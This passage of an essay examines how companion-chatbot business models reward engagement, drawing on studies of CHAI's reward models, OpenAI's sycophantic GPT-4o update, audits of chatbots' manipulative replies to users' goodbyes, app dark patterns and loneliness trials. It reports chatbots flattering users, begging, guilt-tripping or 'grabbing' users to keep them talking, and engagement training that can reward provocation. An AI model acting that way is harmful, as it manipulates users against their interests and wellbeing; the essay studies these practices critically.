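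A company may therefore earn more by charging a flat fee than by charging per minute. Suppose a man would talk to a companion for 3,600 minutes a month on a $10 plan, but for only five minutes at $1 a minute. If computing costs 0.1 cents a minute, the company keeps $6.40 under the flat fee and almost $5 under the per-minute price. This may help explain why so many companion apps sell subscriptions, although they would earn more for each minute if they charged by the minute.

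Flat fees can also bring in money from people who hardly use a service. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier analysed the attendance records and contracts of 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Those on a monthly contract of over $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, so each visit cost them more than $17, when a ten-visit pass would have cost $10 a visit. DellaVigna and Malmendier thought the most likely explanation was that members were overconfident about how often they would go and how promptly they would cancel. On average, monthly members paid $187 for the 2.3 full months between their last visit and the end of their contract.

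Some subscribers to companion apps presumably do the same, so low churn doesn't prove attachment. A company can also reduce churn by making it difficult to cancel, without making the chatbot more appealing.

The heavy user is in the opposite position from the gym members. He pays $10 for 3,600 minutes, or less than a third of a cent a minute, so the flat fee is a bargain for him financially. But the fee stays the same however long he talks, so he can't tell from his bill that he has been talking for too long.

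Advertising may be the most worrying case, because it can give the company the same incentive as a private show to prolong the session, without showing the user a rising price. Each extra minute is profitable once an advertisement earns more than the computing costs. In-app currencies partly hide the price, since 30 coins for a minute's call is harder to feel than a dollar. Tokens do the same on camming sites, but customers there eventually run out and have to decide whether to buy more, which users of a chatbot funded by advertising never have to do.

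### As computing gets cheaper

Computing costs appear in all of these formulas, and they are falling quickly. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

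Suppose computing in the invented example starts at 0.25 cents a minute, the price at which the company prefers the light user, and then becomes 13 times cheaper. The heavy user now costs 69 cents a month to serve, and his lifetime value rises from $12.50 to about $116. The light user's rises only from $42.50 to about $49. The company therefore has much more to gain from attachment than before, even though it has changed neither its fee nor its chatbot.

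The same fall in computing costs would make Character.AI's free users profitable. Computing for these users cost about 2.7 times what the company earned from showing them advertising. At Epoch AI's rate, that gap would close in under five months if everything else stayed the same.

Character.AI's own bill fell much more slowly, by about 30% between 2025 and the first eight months of 2026. The cost per minute may have fallen further, since the bill also depends on how many people used the service and for how long. But Epoch AI measures the cost of a fixed level of performance, and companies often spend the savings on larger models, longer memories or voice. Competitors may also cut their prices as computing gets cheaper, which would reduce the profit on each subscription.

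If the cost per minute becomes negligible, the lifetime value of a subscriber is close to *F*/*c*, the fee divided by churn. The company then loses almost nothing when he talks all night, and gains whenever he puts off cancelling. Under metered billing or advertising, almost all the income from an extra minute becomes profit. The argument that a flat fee makes companies prefer quieter subscribers depends on conversation being expensive, so it weakens as the cost falls.

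## Are companion chatbots trained and designed to keep users talking?

As computing gets cheaper, companion companies have more to gain from users who grow attached. This incentive affects users only if it changes the chatbot or the app. A company could train its model to give replies that make people write back. Its characters could plead with users who try to leave, or its app could reward users for returning every day.

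What a company wants its chatbot to do, what the chatbot does and what keeps users talking can be quite different. A developer may admit to wanting users to stay longer but not have found a way to keep them. An experiment may show that a message keeps people talking, but not whether anyone at the company decided to send it.

### Training on whether the user writes back

CHAI has published an unusually detailed account of how a companion company trains for engagement. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) openly aimed to make chatbots that hold people's attention and bring them back, as they explain in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*.

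They started with GPT-J, a freely available language model that was small even then, and trained it further on novels and other literature. They had found that training on ordinary conversations made its replies bland.

They then needed a way to tell good replies from bad ones. Paying people to rate thousands of replies is slow, so they used existing data from CHAI's users on whether users wrote back, whether they pressed the button for a different reply, and how many stars they gave when prompted for a rating.

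Suppose a user leaves after the chatbot's tenth reply. One version of the method counts the first eight replies as successes and the last two as failures. It doesn't distinguish between a user who got bored and one who left because dinner was ready. Over millions of conversations, though, dull replies should come just before the end more often than good ones.

From these labels, the researchers trained a second, smaller program called a reward model. It takes the latest part of a conversation and a possible reply, and estimates how likely the reply is to succeed. In the version that worked best, the score was

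R(reply) = P(the user sends at least two more messages and doesn't ask for a different reply)

given the conversation so far. Each time a user writes, the chatbot drafts four replies, the reward model scores them, and the app sends the one with the highest score. If a user writes that his boss shouted at him, he might get the draft that asks what he said back rather than the one that only sympathises. The chatbot itself doesn't change, because the reward model merely chooses among its drafts.

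CHAI tested this by randomly giving some of its users the chatbot with a reward model and others the same chatbot without one. It usually compared the average number of messages they sent per conversation over the next twelve hours. For the most promising versions, it followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days.

One reward model made conversations 51% longer. It was trained on 12 million examples to predict whether the user would write back. The largest gain Irvine and colleagues report is 70%. One thirty-day test compared three reward models that predicted different things.

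| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 in every 100 users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30% gain raises that number to 13.

The reward model designed only to keep conversations going lengthened them most but raised retention least. Avoiding replies that users disliked hardly lengthened conversations but raised retention about twice as much. Each of these two retention figures has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, and their ranges don't overlap, so the difference is probably real. The further gain from combining both predictions is less certain.

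This is close to the distinction Kleinberg and his co-authors drew between a better conversation and one that is harder to stop. A company that charges a flat fee should want better replies more than longer conversations, and CHAI's own test suggests that it can improve replies without making conversations much longer.

Star ratings were a poor guide to what keeps users talking. A reward model trained to predict the top rating lengthened conversations by only about 1%, which could easily have been chance. Users gave the top rating 84% of the time, so it was weak evidence that a reply was especially good.

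The paper is good evidence of both intent and effect, because CHAI set out to increase engagement and measured the increase against a control group. But CHAI didn't measure whether users were attached, lonely or glad of the time they spent. The paper also reads like an unfinished draft, with "X%" in place of some results. The gains are dated, since they were improvements on a 2023 chatbot that had no reward model.

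### What CHAI says it does now

CHAI has kept the same goal while changing its methods. In a blog post about the 2023 work, CHAI called retention its "north star metric" but said it used conversation length as a stand-in, because retention takes a month to measure and a bad model could annoy users in the meantime.

CHAI's *Applied Research* page still lists choosing among several drafts as one of the company's techniques. It also lists reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the chatbot itself to produce high-scoring replies more often. According to the page, only better AI increases "metrics such as monetization and engagement". CHAI's *AI Post Training* page describes a talk about "optimizing for user retention" and reports a 30% improvement in retention from blending several models.

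CHAI called its product "the most engaging social AI" in a June 2025 press release that compared the app's mobile engagement with ChatGPT's. Its more recent announcements put more weight on safety. In March 2026, CHAI (2026) said it was balancing fluent conversation against safety guardrails. In July, while the app was going through Apple's review process, CHAI quoted its founder, William Beauchamp, as believing that the latest version was its safest yet. CHAI did not give up the aim of keeping users in either announcement, and a company can pursue both safety and engagement.

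These are mostly promotional statements, so they are better evidence of what CHAI wants than of what it has achieved. According to VoiceRank's summary of a sponsored interview with CHAI's staff, which is a less reliable source, a model trained to maximise engagement started ending every message with a question.

If that is accurate, the likely explanation is that people tend to answer questions, so replies that end with one get more answers, and training makes them more common. A performer who asks about a customer's plans for tomorrow uses the same technique. But the performer can tell when the customer is tired and let him go, whereas training a model only on whether people write back doesn't reward it for letting them leave.

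### Training on approval

A model can learn to flatter users as a cam performer might, even when nobody is trying to keep them talking. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising poor ideas and agreeing with almost anything, a tendency known as sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

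In an account published in early May, OpenAI attributed the problem partly to how it had used feedback. ChatGPT users can give each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the company had added these votes to the signals it trained the model on. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, and OpenAI thought the votes had weakened its main training signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

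The usual tests didn't catch this. The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. It later said this had been the wrong decision.

Nothing in this account suggests that OpenAI wanted to hold users' attention, and thumbs-up ratings don't measure how long people keep talking. The episode shows that a company can accidentally produce a chatbot that flatters users, and that users may like it at first. Performers learn to flatter in much the same way, from tips, though they usually do it knowingly.

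OpenAI treated ChatGPT's flattery as a fault because people use the chatbot for advice and sometimes need it to disagree with them. A company that makes companion chatbots might not notice the fault, because a character that admires everything the user does could seem to be working as intended.

### Replies to a goodbye

If a customer in a private show says he has to go, the performer may give him a reason to stay another minute. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines whether companion chatbots do something similar.

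Researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all. A farewell appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. The figure was about 12% both for a wellness app called Flourish and for an earlier experiment with a companion chatbot. People who had exchanged more messages were more likely to say goodbye, and more than half did in the longest conversations.

The researchers then tested six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, CHAI and Flourish. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say something like "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

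In the five apps other than Flourish, an average of 37.4% of the replies used tactics to keep the user talking, or about 31% if Flourish is included. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on CHAI. Flourish, which is owned by a public benefit corporation, had no such replies, so a companion built on a language model doesn't have to use these tactics.

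A program wrote the user's side of every conversation behind the abstract's 1,200 "real farewells"; only the companions' replies were real. Most people leave without saying goodbye. If 12 to 23% of conversations include a farewell, and 37% of farewells get a manipulative reply, such a reply would appear in roughly 4 to 9% of conversations. This estimate is rough because the researchers counted farewells and tested replies on mostly different apps.

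De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies work. They paid 1,161 American adults to chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built using GPT-4, and then send a farewell. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages based on the audit. People could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. Those who stayed got extra pay, but they didn't know about it when they decided.

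In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a farewell and one of these replies, then rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it. The neutral reply in that experiment was blander. The table combines the results.

| Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent after the goodbye | Seconds spent after the goodbye | Intention to stop using the app, out of 100 |
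|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user and begs him to stay | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Demands an answer before he goes | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs his arm and says he isn't going | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

Another 3% of the manipulative replies in the audit ignored the farewell, a tactic the experiments didn't test. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.

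All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral goodbye did. The most effective was the hint at something unsaid, which led people to send up to 14 times more messages. The multiple is that large because hardly anyone wrote anything after a neutral goodbye. With the hint, people sent between three and four more messages, of about five words each, and stayed less than a minute and a half longer.

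For a performer who charges $3 a minute, an extra 82 seconds would be worth about $4. A chatbot company with a flat fee would gain only if the tactic brought people back or if the company showed them advertisements during the extra time. PolyBuzz and Talkie carried advertising and had the highest rates of manipulative replies, but CHAI also carried advertising and had the lowest rate of the five apps. Five apps are too few to show whether advertising makes a difference.

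### Staying to argue

De Freitas and colleagues asked people who kept talking to Jessie how they had felt on reading the reply, and found that neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why they stayed.

Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, since people had to write back to learn what Jessie wanted to say. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words after each of the five tactics, but not why they spent more time in the chat. The researchers think angry people wrote in short bursts to correct the chatbot and then left.

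They also read 250 of the conversations in which people had written back. In three-quarters of these, the person repeated that they were leaving. Some were annoyed, especially when Jessie grabbed their arm, and wrote things like "Are you threatening me?" Others were polite. One person whom Jessie had tried to restrain offered to talk again after eight that evening.

Staying to argue or to hear the end of a sentence isn't attachment. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the hint worked about as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it apparently didn't need a relationship to work. The polite replies are a little closer to attachment, because they suggest that some people felt they owed the program a decent goodbye.

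We can't tell from the experiment how someone would react to a companion he had talked to every night for a year. Begging might make him feel guilty and stay much longer, or he might have learned to ignore it.

A company that measures engagement may not distinguish affection from irritation. A user who writes "Are you threatening me?" and then "I'm leaving" has sent two more messages. Unless he also asked for a different reply, the reward model that worked best for CHAI in 2023 would have scored the chatbot's threat as a success.

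Training could therefore teach a chatbot to provoke people. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, by Pang, Roller and colleagues, reports signs of this in models trained on conversations with Meta's BlenderBot chatbot. Optimising for longer conversations could make the models more controversial or unfriendly, while optimising for positive reactions from users could make them less so.

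A company that measured retention would be more likely to notice the damage. People who read the begging or the restraining message said they were much more likely to give up the app, and more likely to warn others about it. The average rating of whether the company deserved to be sued was 17 out of 100 for the neutral reply and 37 for the restraining message. The hint kept people longest without making them any more likely to say they would leave. These were reactions to an imaginary app, though, and people often don't do what they say they will.

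### Whether anyone planned the goodbyes

De Freitas told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that an app can learn from users' signals and keep using "whatever's most effective". The audit didn't test whether companies do this. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the manipulative goodbyes come from training, from the developers' instructions or from something the models picked up incidentally.

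The mix of replies doesn't look carefully planned. Begging was the second most common tactic in the audit, but in the experiments it extended conversations the least and put people off almost as much as a chatbot describing itself grabbing their arm. A company that had tested its replies to goodbyes would probably have dropped the begging and hinted more often.

CHAI's rate of manipulative goodbyes is lower than Replika's or Character.AI's, which also suggests that training for engagement isn't the main cause. If it were, one would expect CHAI's rate to be higher. Perhaps the company learned from years of measuring retention that clingy chatbots drive people away, though one audit can't establish that.

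Some of the replies may come from how the characters were written. The researchers chose popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and users create many of the characters on such services. A possessive boyfriend character who says "No, you're not going" may be following a description that another user wrote. The company is still responsible for what its app sends, and it could screen out such replies.

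The audit is therefore good evidence of a pattern, and the experiments are good evidence that the pattern has a small, immediate effect, but neither is evidence that anyone planned it. The pattern may also have changed since 2025. In November 2026 Apple removed Talkie from its App Store after reports that its characters had sent sexual messages to children (Sorace, 2026, *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*).

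A performer who begged a regular not to leave would see his face and hear about it next time, so they might learn within a week that he found it tiresome. A chatbot can repeat the same mistake with millions of people until someone at the company looks for it.

### Rewards, levels and notifications

The interface can be better evidence of intent than the conversation. A language model may produce clingy replies by accident when a user says goodbye, but somebody has to decide to give users coins for opening an app every day.

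Rauh and colleagues examined the interfaces of the five companion apps they tested in November 2025. One researcher followed a script on a freshly reset phone, and two then reviewed the recordings and marked each app's dark patterns, which are designs that benefit the company at the user's expense.

The researchers found 87 places where an app hid, delayed or distorted information and 100 where it skewed the user's choices. Replika had the most of these, with 50. The researchers also marked 89 other possible dark patterns. They disagreed about 23 of the 276 cases, often because it was hard to say when ordinary marketing becomes manipulation.

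Many of these had little to do with keeping people talking. More than half of the skewed choices were lopsided layouts, such as a large button to subscribe and a small X to decline, which a meal-kit company might also use. These layouts show that the apps push people to pay.

Other features do seem intended to bring users back. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency the first time they opened the app each day. Linky and Paradot also rewarded them for turning on notifications. These rewards suit a company that charges a flat fee, because they encourage a daily habit without encouraging long conversations.

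Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive, and users had to find at least four settings on two screens to turn them off. Performers also message regulars between shows, but they could not write to every customer dozens of times a day and still have time to perform.

Some features turn the relationship into a game. Linky, Paradot and Replika all tracked the user's relationship with a character in levels, and new levels unlocked features such as more intimacy. Replika's character also kept a diary of what it had supposedly done while the user was away, and some entries seemed meant to get the user talking about himself. The nearest equivalent to a level on a camming site is a shared tip target, but reaching it earns the room a show rather than a closer friendship.

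Near the end, the researchers told each character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's reply included "Wait, please don't go!" and Linky's character asked why they would do that. HiWaifu's character walked away, with a slight attempt to make them feel guilty, and Paradot's sent only a picture of a blank face. One reply from each app can't show how often it pleads, but these replies suggest that a user who tries to cancel may face the same tactics as one who says goodnight.

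Rauh and colleagues used a definition of a dark pattern that ignores the designer's intent, so their counts don't show motive. They didn't measure whether any feature kept people longer, and they saw only what a new user would see. They found complaints about similar behaviour in Google Play reviews, but they had searched for the reviews that best matched each behaviour, so their results can't show how common the complaints were.

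### What four developers said

Effie Webb interviewed four people who had built small companion or role-play apps (*Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy*, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2026). They were frank about their motives.

Minh Luong, who built OpenCharacter and later sold it, said the aim was to "just maximise engagement", and that all the incentives pushed developers to make people spend more time on their apps. He said OpenCharacter's users averaged about half an hour a day, and the top 1% spent three to four hours. His account is easier to believe because he had become uncomfortable with the industry and no longer had an app to promote. But the long hours don't prove that his design kept people talking, since people who like role-play might spend that long on any similar app.

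Noé Campo, who built Seewa AI, did not seem to want to keep free users talking. "The game is to restrict as much free usage as possible," he said. His site gives users ten free messages a day and then asks them to subscribe for $12.49 or $24.99 a month. They can also choose a character's looks for free, but the site asks them to pay when they click "create." Dennis Colley's site, HereHaven, gives everyone unlimited messages and charges for longer replies and extra features.

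Luong and Campo don't really contradict each other. Free conversation costs the developer money, as it does at Character.AI, so a developer may limit it and still want users to care enough to pay for more. A performer who stays clothed in the open room and charges for a private show makes a similar calculation.

Developers who want this don't necessarily achieve it. Seewa had nearly 400 users and was bringing in about $100 a month, roughly what eight people on the cheaper plan would pay. Campo called getting people to pay "the ugly part". The fourth developer, Rudolf Fancsiki, said that anyone who only wanted money would drop all the guardrails, but he was talking about the industry rather than his own app.

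These interviews are the most direct evidence of intent outside CHAI's own research. But they cover only four small developers who were willing to talk, so they aren't evidence of what the managers of Replika or Character.AI say in private.

Campo had also automated one of the most effective things a performer does. If a user doesn't write for several days, Seewa sends him an email based on their last conversation, such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" A performer who asks a regular about his new job has to remember it or look it up, and will probably do so only for customers who matter to them. Campo's program can send such an email to every user, though no one has actually missed the user. The site promised that users' conversations with a companion would stay private, but Campo could read all of them.

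## Are customers worse off when they stay longer and grow attached?

Someone who spends hours with a performer or a chatbot and grows attached may be better off for it. To find out, researchers would have to know how the same person would have fared if they had left sooner or never started. Researchers have begun to test this with chatbots, though mostly in studies lasting a few weeks. For camming, they have little evidence beyond customers' self-reports.

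### What camming customers report

Most studies of camming are about performers, as Xtine Milrod, who studies people who pay for sexual experiences, noted in PsyPost's *New study sheds light on the psychological complexities of adult webcam viewers* (2023). Milrod and Martin Monto surveyed 10,570 Chaturbate viewers recruited through the site in 2022. Two-fifths had not had a sexual partner in the past year. Almost two-thirds thought watching improved their mood, and just over half said it made them feel better about their sex lives, though about a quarter reported less positive experiences.

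These answers are hard to apply to regulars. Most Chaturbate viewers never tip, so most respondents probably watch for free. The survey also missed anyone who had run up debts and left the site, because only current viewers would have seen the invitation.

*Erotic webcam viewers experience conflicting emotions and ethical tensions* (Dolan, 2025) describes comments that about 12% of survey respondents added in their own words. Some people with disabilities or severe social anxiety wrote that camming was their only form of intimacy. A few had formed lasting relationships with performers or married them. Others said they couldn't stop watching despite mounting debts and worsening mental health. Many felt manipulated into spending too much, and some were angry that the sites profited from lonely people without offering them any help.

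These comments are probably the best evidence that camming seriously harms some of its customers. They can't show how many, since people with strong feelings are more likely to comment. They also can't show whether camming made these customers lonely or whether they were already lonely when they started.

The LiveJasmin survey by Balzarini and colleagues is more useful on attachment, because everyone in its customer group was a paying member. Members who had put more into the relationship, including time, money and emotional energy, were more committed to it. Having good alternatives made no significant difference to their commitment, although the site offered many other performers. A man who has spent $5,000 on one performer may stay because he enjoys her company, or because leaving would make the money feel wasted. The survey can't separate these reasons, and only the second suggests he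 would be better off leaving.

Balzarini told Dolan that she would like to follow people who are new to camming, to see how it affects their loneliness, mental health and other relationships. Until someone does this, the closest evidence is a survey of more than 8,000 Americans by the Kinsey Institute (2019). Some kinds of "sex tech" users, but not all, reported less loneliness and depression than non-users, though "sex tech" is a much broader category than camming. The technology may have helped them, or people who were already less lonely and depressed may have been more willing to try it.

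### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Researchers know more about chatbots because they have run randomised trials, which assign people to different versions by chance. The groups start out much alike, so the chatbot probably caused any difference between them at the end.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of talking with three kinds of topic. Participants typed, spoke to a neutral voice or spoke to a more expressive one. They either chose their own subjects or got a daily prompt, which was personal for some, such as what they were most grateful for, and impersonal for others, such as how historical events shaped modern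 technology.

The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (compulsive use that causes trouble in the rest of someone's life).

People who got the expressive voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those who typed. At a given level of daily use, they were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, although the advantage faded among people who talked most. This is evidence against the idea that designs that hold people longer generally harm them, but the comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the researchers adjusted for daily use, which the voices had themselves increased.

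Conversations about personal subjects are the closest to what a companion chatbot offers. People who had them ended up slightly lonelier, but less dependent on the chatbot, than people who could talk about anything.

Across all the groups, people who talked for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the month. They also saw less of other people and were more dependent on ChatGPT. But the researchers didn't randomly assign how long people talked. They set a minimum of five minutes and let people choose whether to go on, so the results don't establish that long use does harm.

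Suppose a woman's boyfriend leaves her in the second week of the study. She starts talking to ChatGPT for twenty minutes a night, and at the end of the month she is lonely. The breakup caused both the long conversations and the loneliness. The researchers took account of how lonely people were at the start, but that can't correct for a breakup in week two.

The researchers also hadn't committed in advance to testing the link with daily use. A related paper on the same trial, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists two questions they did commit to, one about voices and one about personal conversations.

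The trial had no group that went without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did time spent with other people, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both. Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, far below the two hours reported for Character.AI, and over 70% of the participants had never used a companion chatbot. We therefore can't learn much from the trial about someone who talks to the same character every evening for a year.

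### Wanting more and liking less

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closer to randomising attachment itself in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They controlled how strongly a model's replies encouraged people to form a relationship with it.

The researchers used a steering vector, a set of numbers that they could add to or subtract from the internal calculations of Llama 3.1, a freely available language model, as it wrote. Adding the vector made the model warmer, more humorous, and more inclined to express feelings and talk about its supposed life. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers could vary the strength smoothly, and they tested five settings from −1 to +1.

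For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of these five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday. The experiment also randomized whether they discussed personal and emotional matters or British politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. The table compares people who got a warm version with those who got a cold one. Differences are on scales from 0 to 100, except for the two health measures.

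| What people reported | Warm versions compared with cold ones | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | 7.4 points higher | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference | No clear change in the gap |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 points higher | Fell in both groups, faster with warm versions |
| Sadness when the conversations ended | 6.0 points higher | Rose in both groups, faster with warm versions |
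| Wish for AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher | Measured only at the start and end |
| Emotional health | No detectable difference | Measured only at the start and end |
| Social health (loneliness and connections with people) | No detectable difference | Measured only at the start and end |

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking something and wanting it. The two usually go together, but a gambler may want to play more even as he enjoys it less. Kirk and colleagues found a mild version of this in people who talked to a warm model. They enjoyed it less as the weeks passed, but became sadder about the conversations ending and were left with a stronger wish for AI companionship.

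Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose the model. Some of it may have been ordinary regret, like that felt at the end of a holiday. When the researchers offered people the chance to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, 44% did. In another study, 1,506 people talked to a model only once and got the same offer a month later. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month of conversations, but people weren't randomly assigned to the two studies.

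The researchers also looked at how each person's feelings changed. In 23% of people, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers call a sign of dependency forming. About a quarter of people would show this pattern if wanting and liking each went up or down at random, so the 23% figure is weak evidence on its own. The difference between the groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who got a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more person showed the pattern. With both a warm model and emotional conversations, it was one more for every 11 people.

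None of this made people measurably less healthy. The estimates for emotional health were precise enough to rule out all but very small effects in either direction. People who used warm models came to want something that did them no detectable good compared with a cold model, which is a reason for concern but isn't the same as harm.

People who had emotional conversations ended the month in slightly poorer emotional health than people who had discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with people who had talked to a model only once. The emotional talkers were no worse off than that group, while the political talkers were better off. This suggests that the emotional talkers had missed a benefit rather than been harmed, though again the comparison with the single conversation wasn't randomised.

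People were most attached at the moderate warmth setting of +0.5, which they also found most appealing, while full warmth put them off. A company that adjusted a chatbot only to make people like it would therefore end up near the setting that made them most attached. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 was already at about +0.28.

Because every conversation lasted about the same time, the trial can't show whether longer ones would have done more harm or good. It also tested a general sample of British adults, most of whom hadn't used AI for company in the past year. Lonely people might gain more from a warm companion, or find it harder to give up.

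### Relief from loneliness

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews some experiments that found clearer benefits. In experiments De Freitas ran with three colleagues, talking to an AI companion made people feel less lonely for a while. It helped more than watching YouTube, writing in a journal or talking to an assistant built for tasks, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard.

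The relief came back each day over a week of use, but it didn't build up. A man who feels better after an hour with his companion on Monday may be just as lonely on Tuesday evening. He has a good reason to open the app again, and the company sees a loyal user. Someone who takes a painkiller every day for a bad back is in a similar position. We wouldn't normally say the painkiller is harming him, though we would worry if it stopped him from seeing a doctor.

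A chatbot may also be a poor substitute for human contact. In another study that De Freitas reviews, texting every day with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a companion chatbot. The people with human partners had briefly met them face to face first, which may explain some of the difference. A six-week trial at a college found that students who got a companion app designed for wellness felt less lonely and more connected to their university than students who didn't.

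These results conflict less with those of Kirk and colleagues than they seem to. Kirk and colleagues compared warm chatbots with cold ones, so if both relieved loneliness equally, their trial would have found no difference. They also measured loneliness after a month, while De Freitas and colleagues mostly measured how people felt soon after a conversation. Kirk and colleagues did find that people's moods were better just after talking to a warm model, but this effect faded over the month.

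An average can hide large effects on a few people. In one study, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped stop them from killing themselves. They may have been wrong about the cause, but even if only a few were right, the benefit to them would matter more than a small change in the average loneliness score.

### Why lonely users don't prove that chatbots cause loneliness

Many people now use AI for company, although surveys define this differently. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) puts the share at 27% of American adults who use the internet. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used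 it as a friend reported more loneliness.

The researchers warned that they couldn't tell whether loneliness had led people to use AI, using AI had affected their social lives, or something else explained both. Loneliness leading people to AI could easily produce the result, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose that 300 out of 1,000 young people are lonely. Half of them use an AI friend, and so do a quarter of the other 700. That makes 325 users and 675 non-users, about the same share of users as in Gallup's survey. Suppose also that the AI friend has no effect on anyone's loneliness.

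| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use an AI friend | 150 | 175 | 46% |
| Don't use one | 150 | 525 | 22% |

The users are twice as likely to be lonely, even though the AI has had no effect on them. If it cured the loneliness of one in five of its lonely users, 37% of users would still be lonely, and a survey would make the product look harmful even though it had helped.

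We have some evidence that this sort of selection happens. Gallup found that young people who had friends they knew only online were more likely to use AI for company. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 adult users of Character.AI for *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* and found that those with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use it mainly for companionship. The link was weak, though, so a small social circle explains only a little of who uses chatbots this way.

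Only 12% of the people in this survey, or about 130, gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. But about half of the whole sample used words like "friend" or "partner" when asked to describe their favourite chatbot. The researchers also analysed 4,664 chats donated by 237 people, 93% of whom had at least one chat that looked like companionship. Apparently, people either don't notice that they use chatbots for companionship or don't like to say so.

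People who mainly wanted companionship reported lower well-being than other users. Zhang and colleagues stress that this gap was wider among those who used chatbots more intensely, a measure that combined time, number of chatbots and feelings about them. The gap widened because more intense use went with higher well-being among other users, with a coefficient of 0.30. For people who mainly wanted companionship, the researchers' model adds a coefficient of −0.31, which cancels the first, so their well-being was about the same however intensely they used chatbots. The results therefore don't show that heavy companionship users are worse off than light ones.

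Confiding in the chatbot was a worse sign. Among people who mainly wanted companionship, those more willing to tell chatbots private things reported lower well-being. The most revealing conversations were often about emotional distress, and 18% of them included suicidal thoughts. People in distress have more to confide, so the chatbot may not have caused their unhappiness. Neither this result nor the one about intensity was clear when the researchers identified companionship users from people's descriptions of their chatbots.

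Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs that chatbots make up for a lack of friends. If they did, having few friends should be less strongly linked to lower well-being among people who use chatbots for company. The link was about as strong for them as for everyone else. This is evidence that chatbots don't make up for a lack of friends, although a survey taken at one time can't show how these users would have felt without them.

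### When users call it addiction

Some users are sure that chatbots have harmed them. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments in which people described being hooked on chatbots. The "AI genie" is the experience of getting exactly what you want with hardly any effort.

The researchers found three patterns. Some people became absorbed in role-play, some relied on a chatbot as a friend or partner, and others couldn't stop asking questions. Only the second closely resembles a regular's attachment to a camming performer. Someone who role-plays all night may care little about any one character, and a company could profit from those long hours without making him attached.

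Many of the symptoms matched those that psychologists look for in gambling or gaming addiction. People wrote that their use conflicted with the rest of their lives, and that they had tried to stop but started again. The app could make leaving harder. When a user tried to delete a Character.AI account in 2025, a message warned that he would lose his chats, his characters and "the love that we shared".

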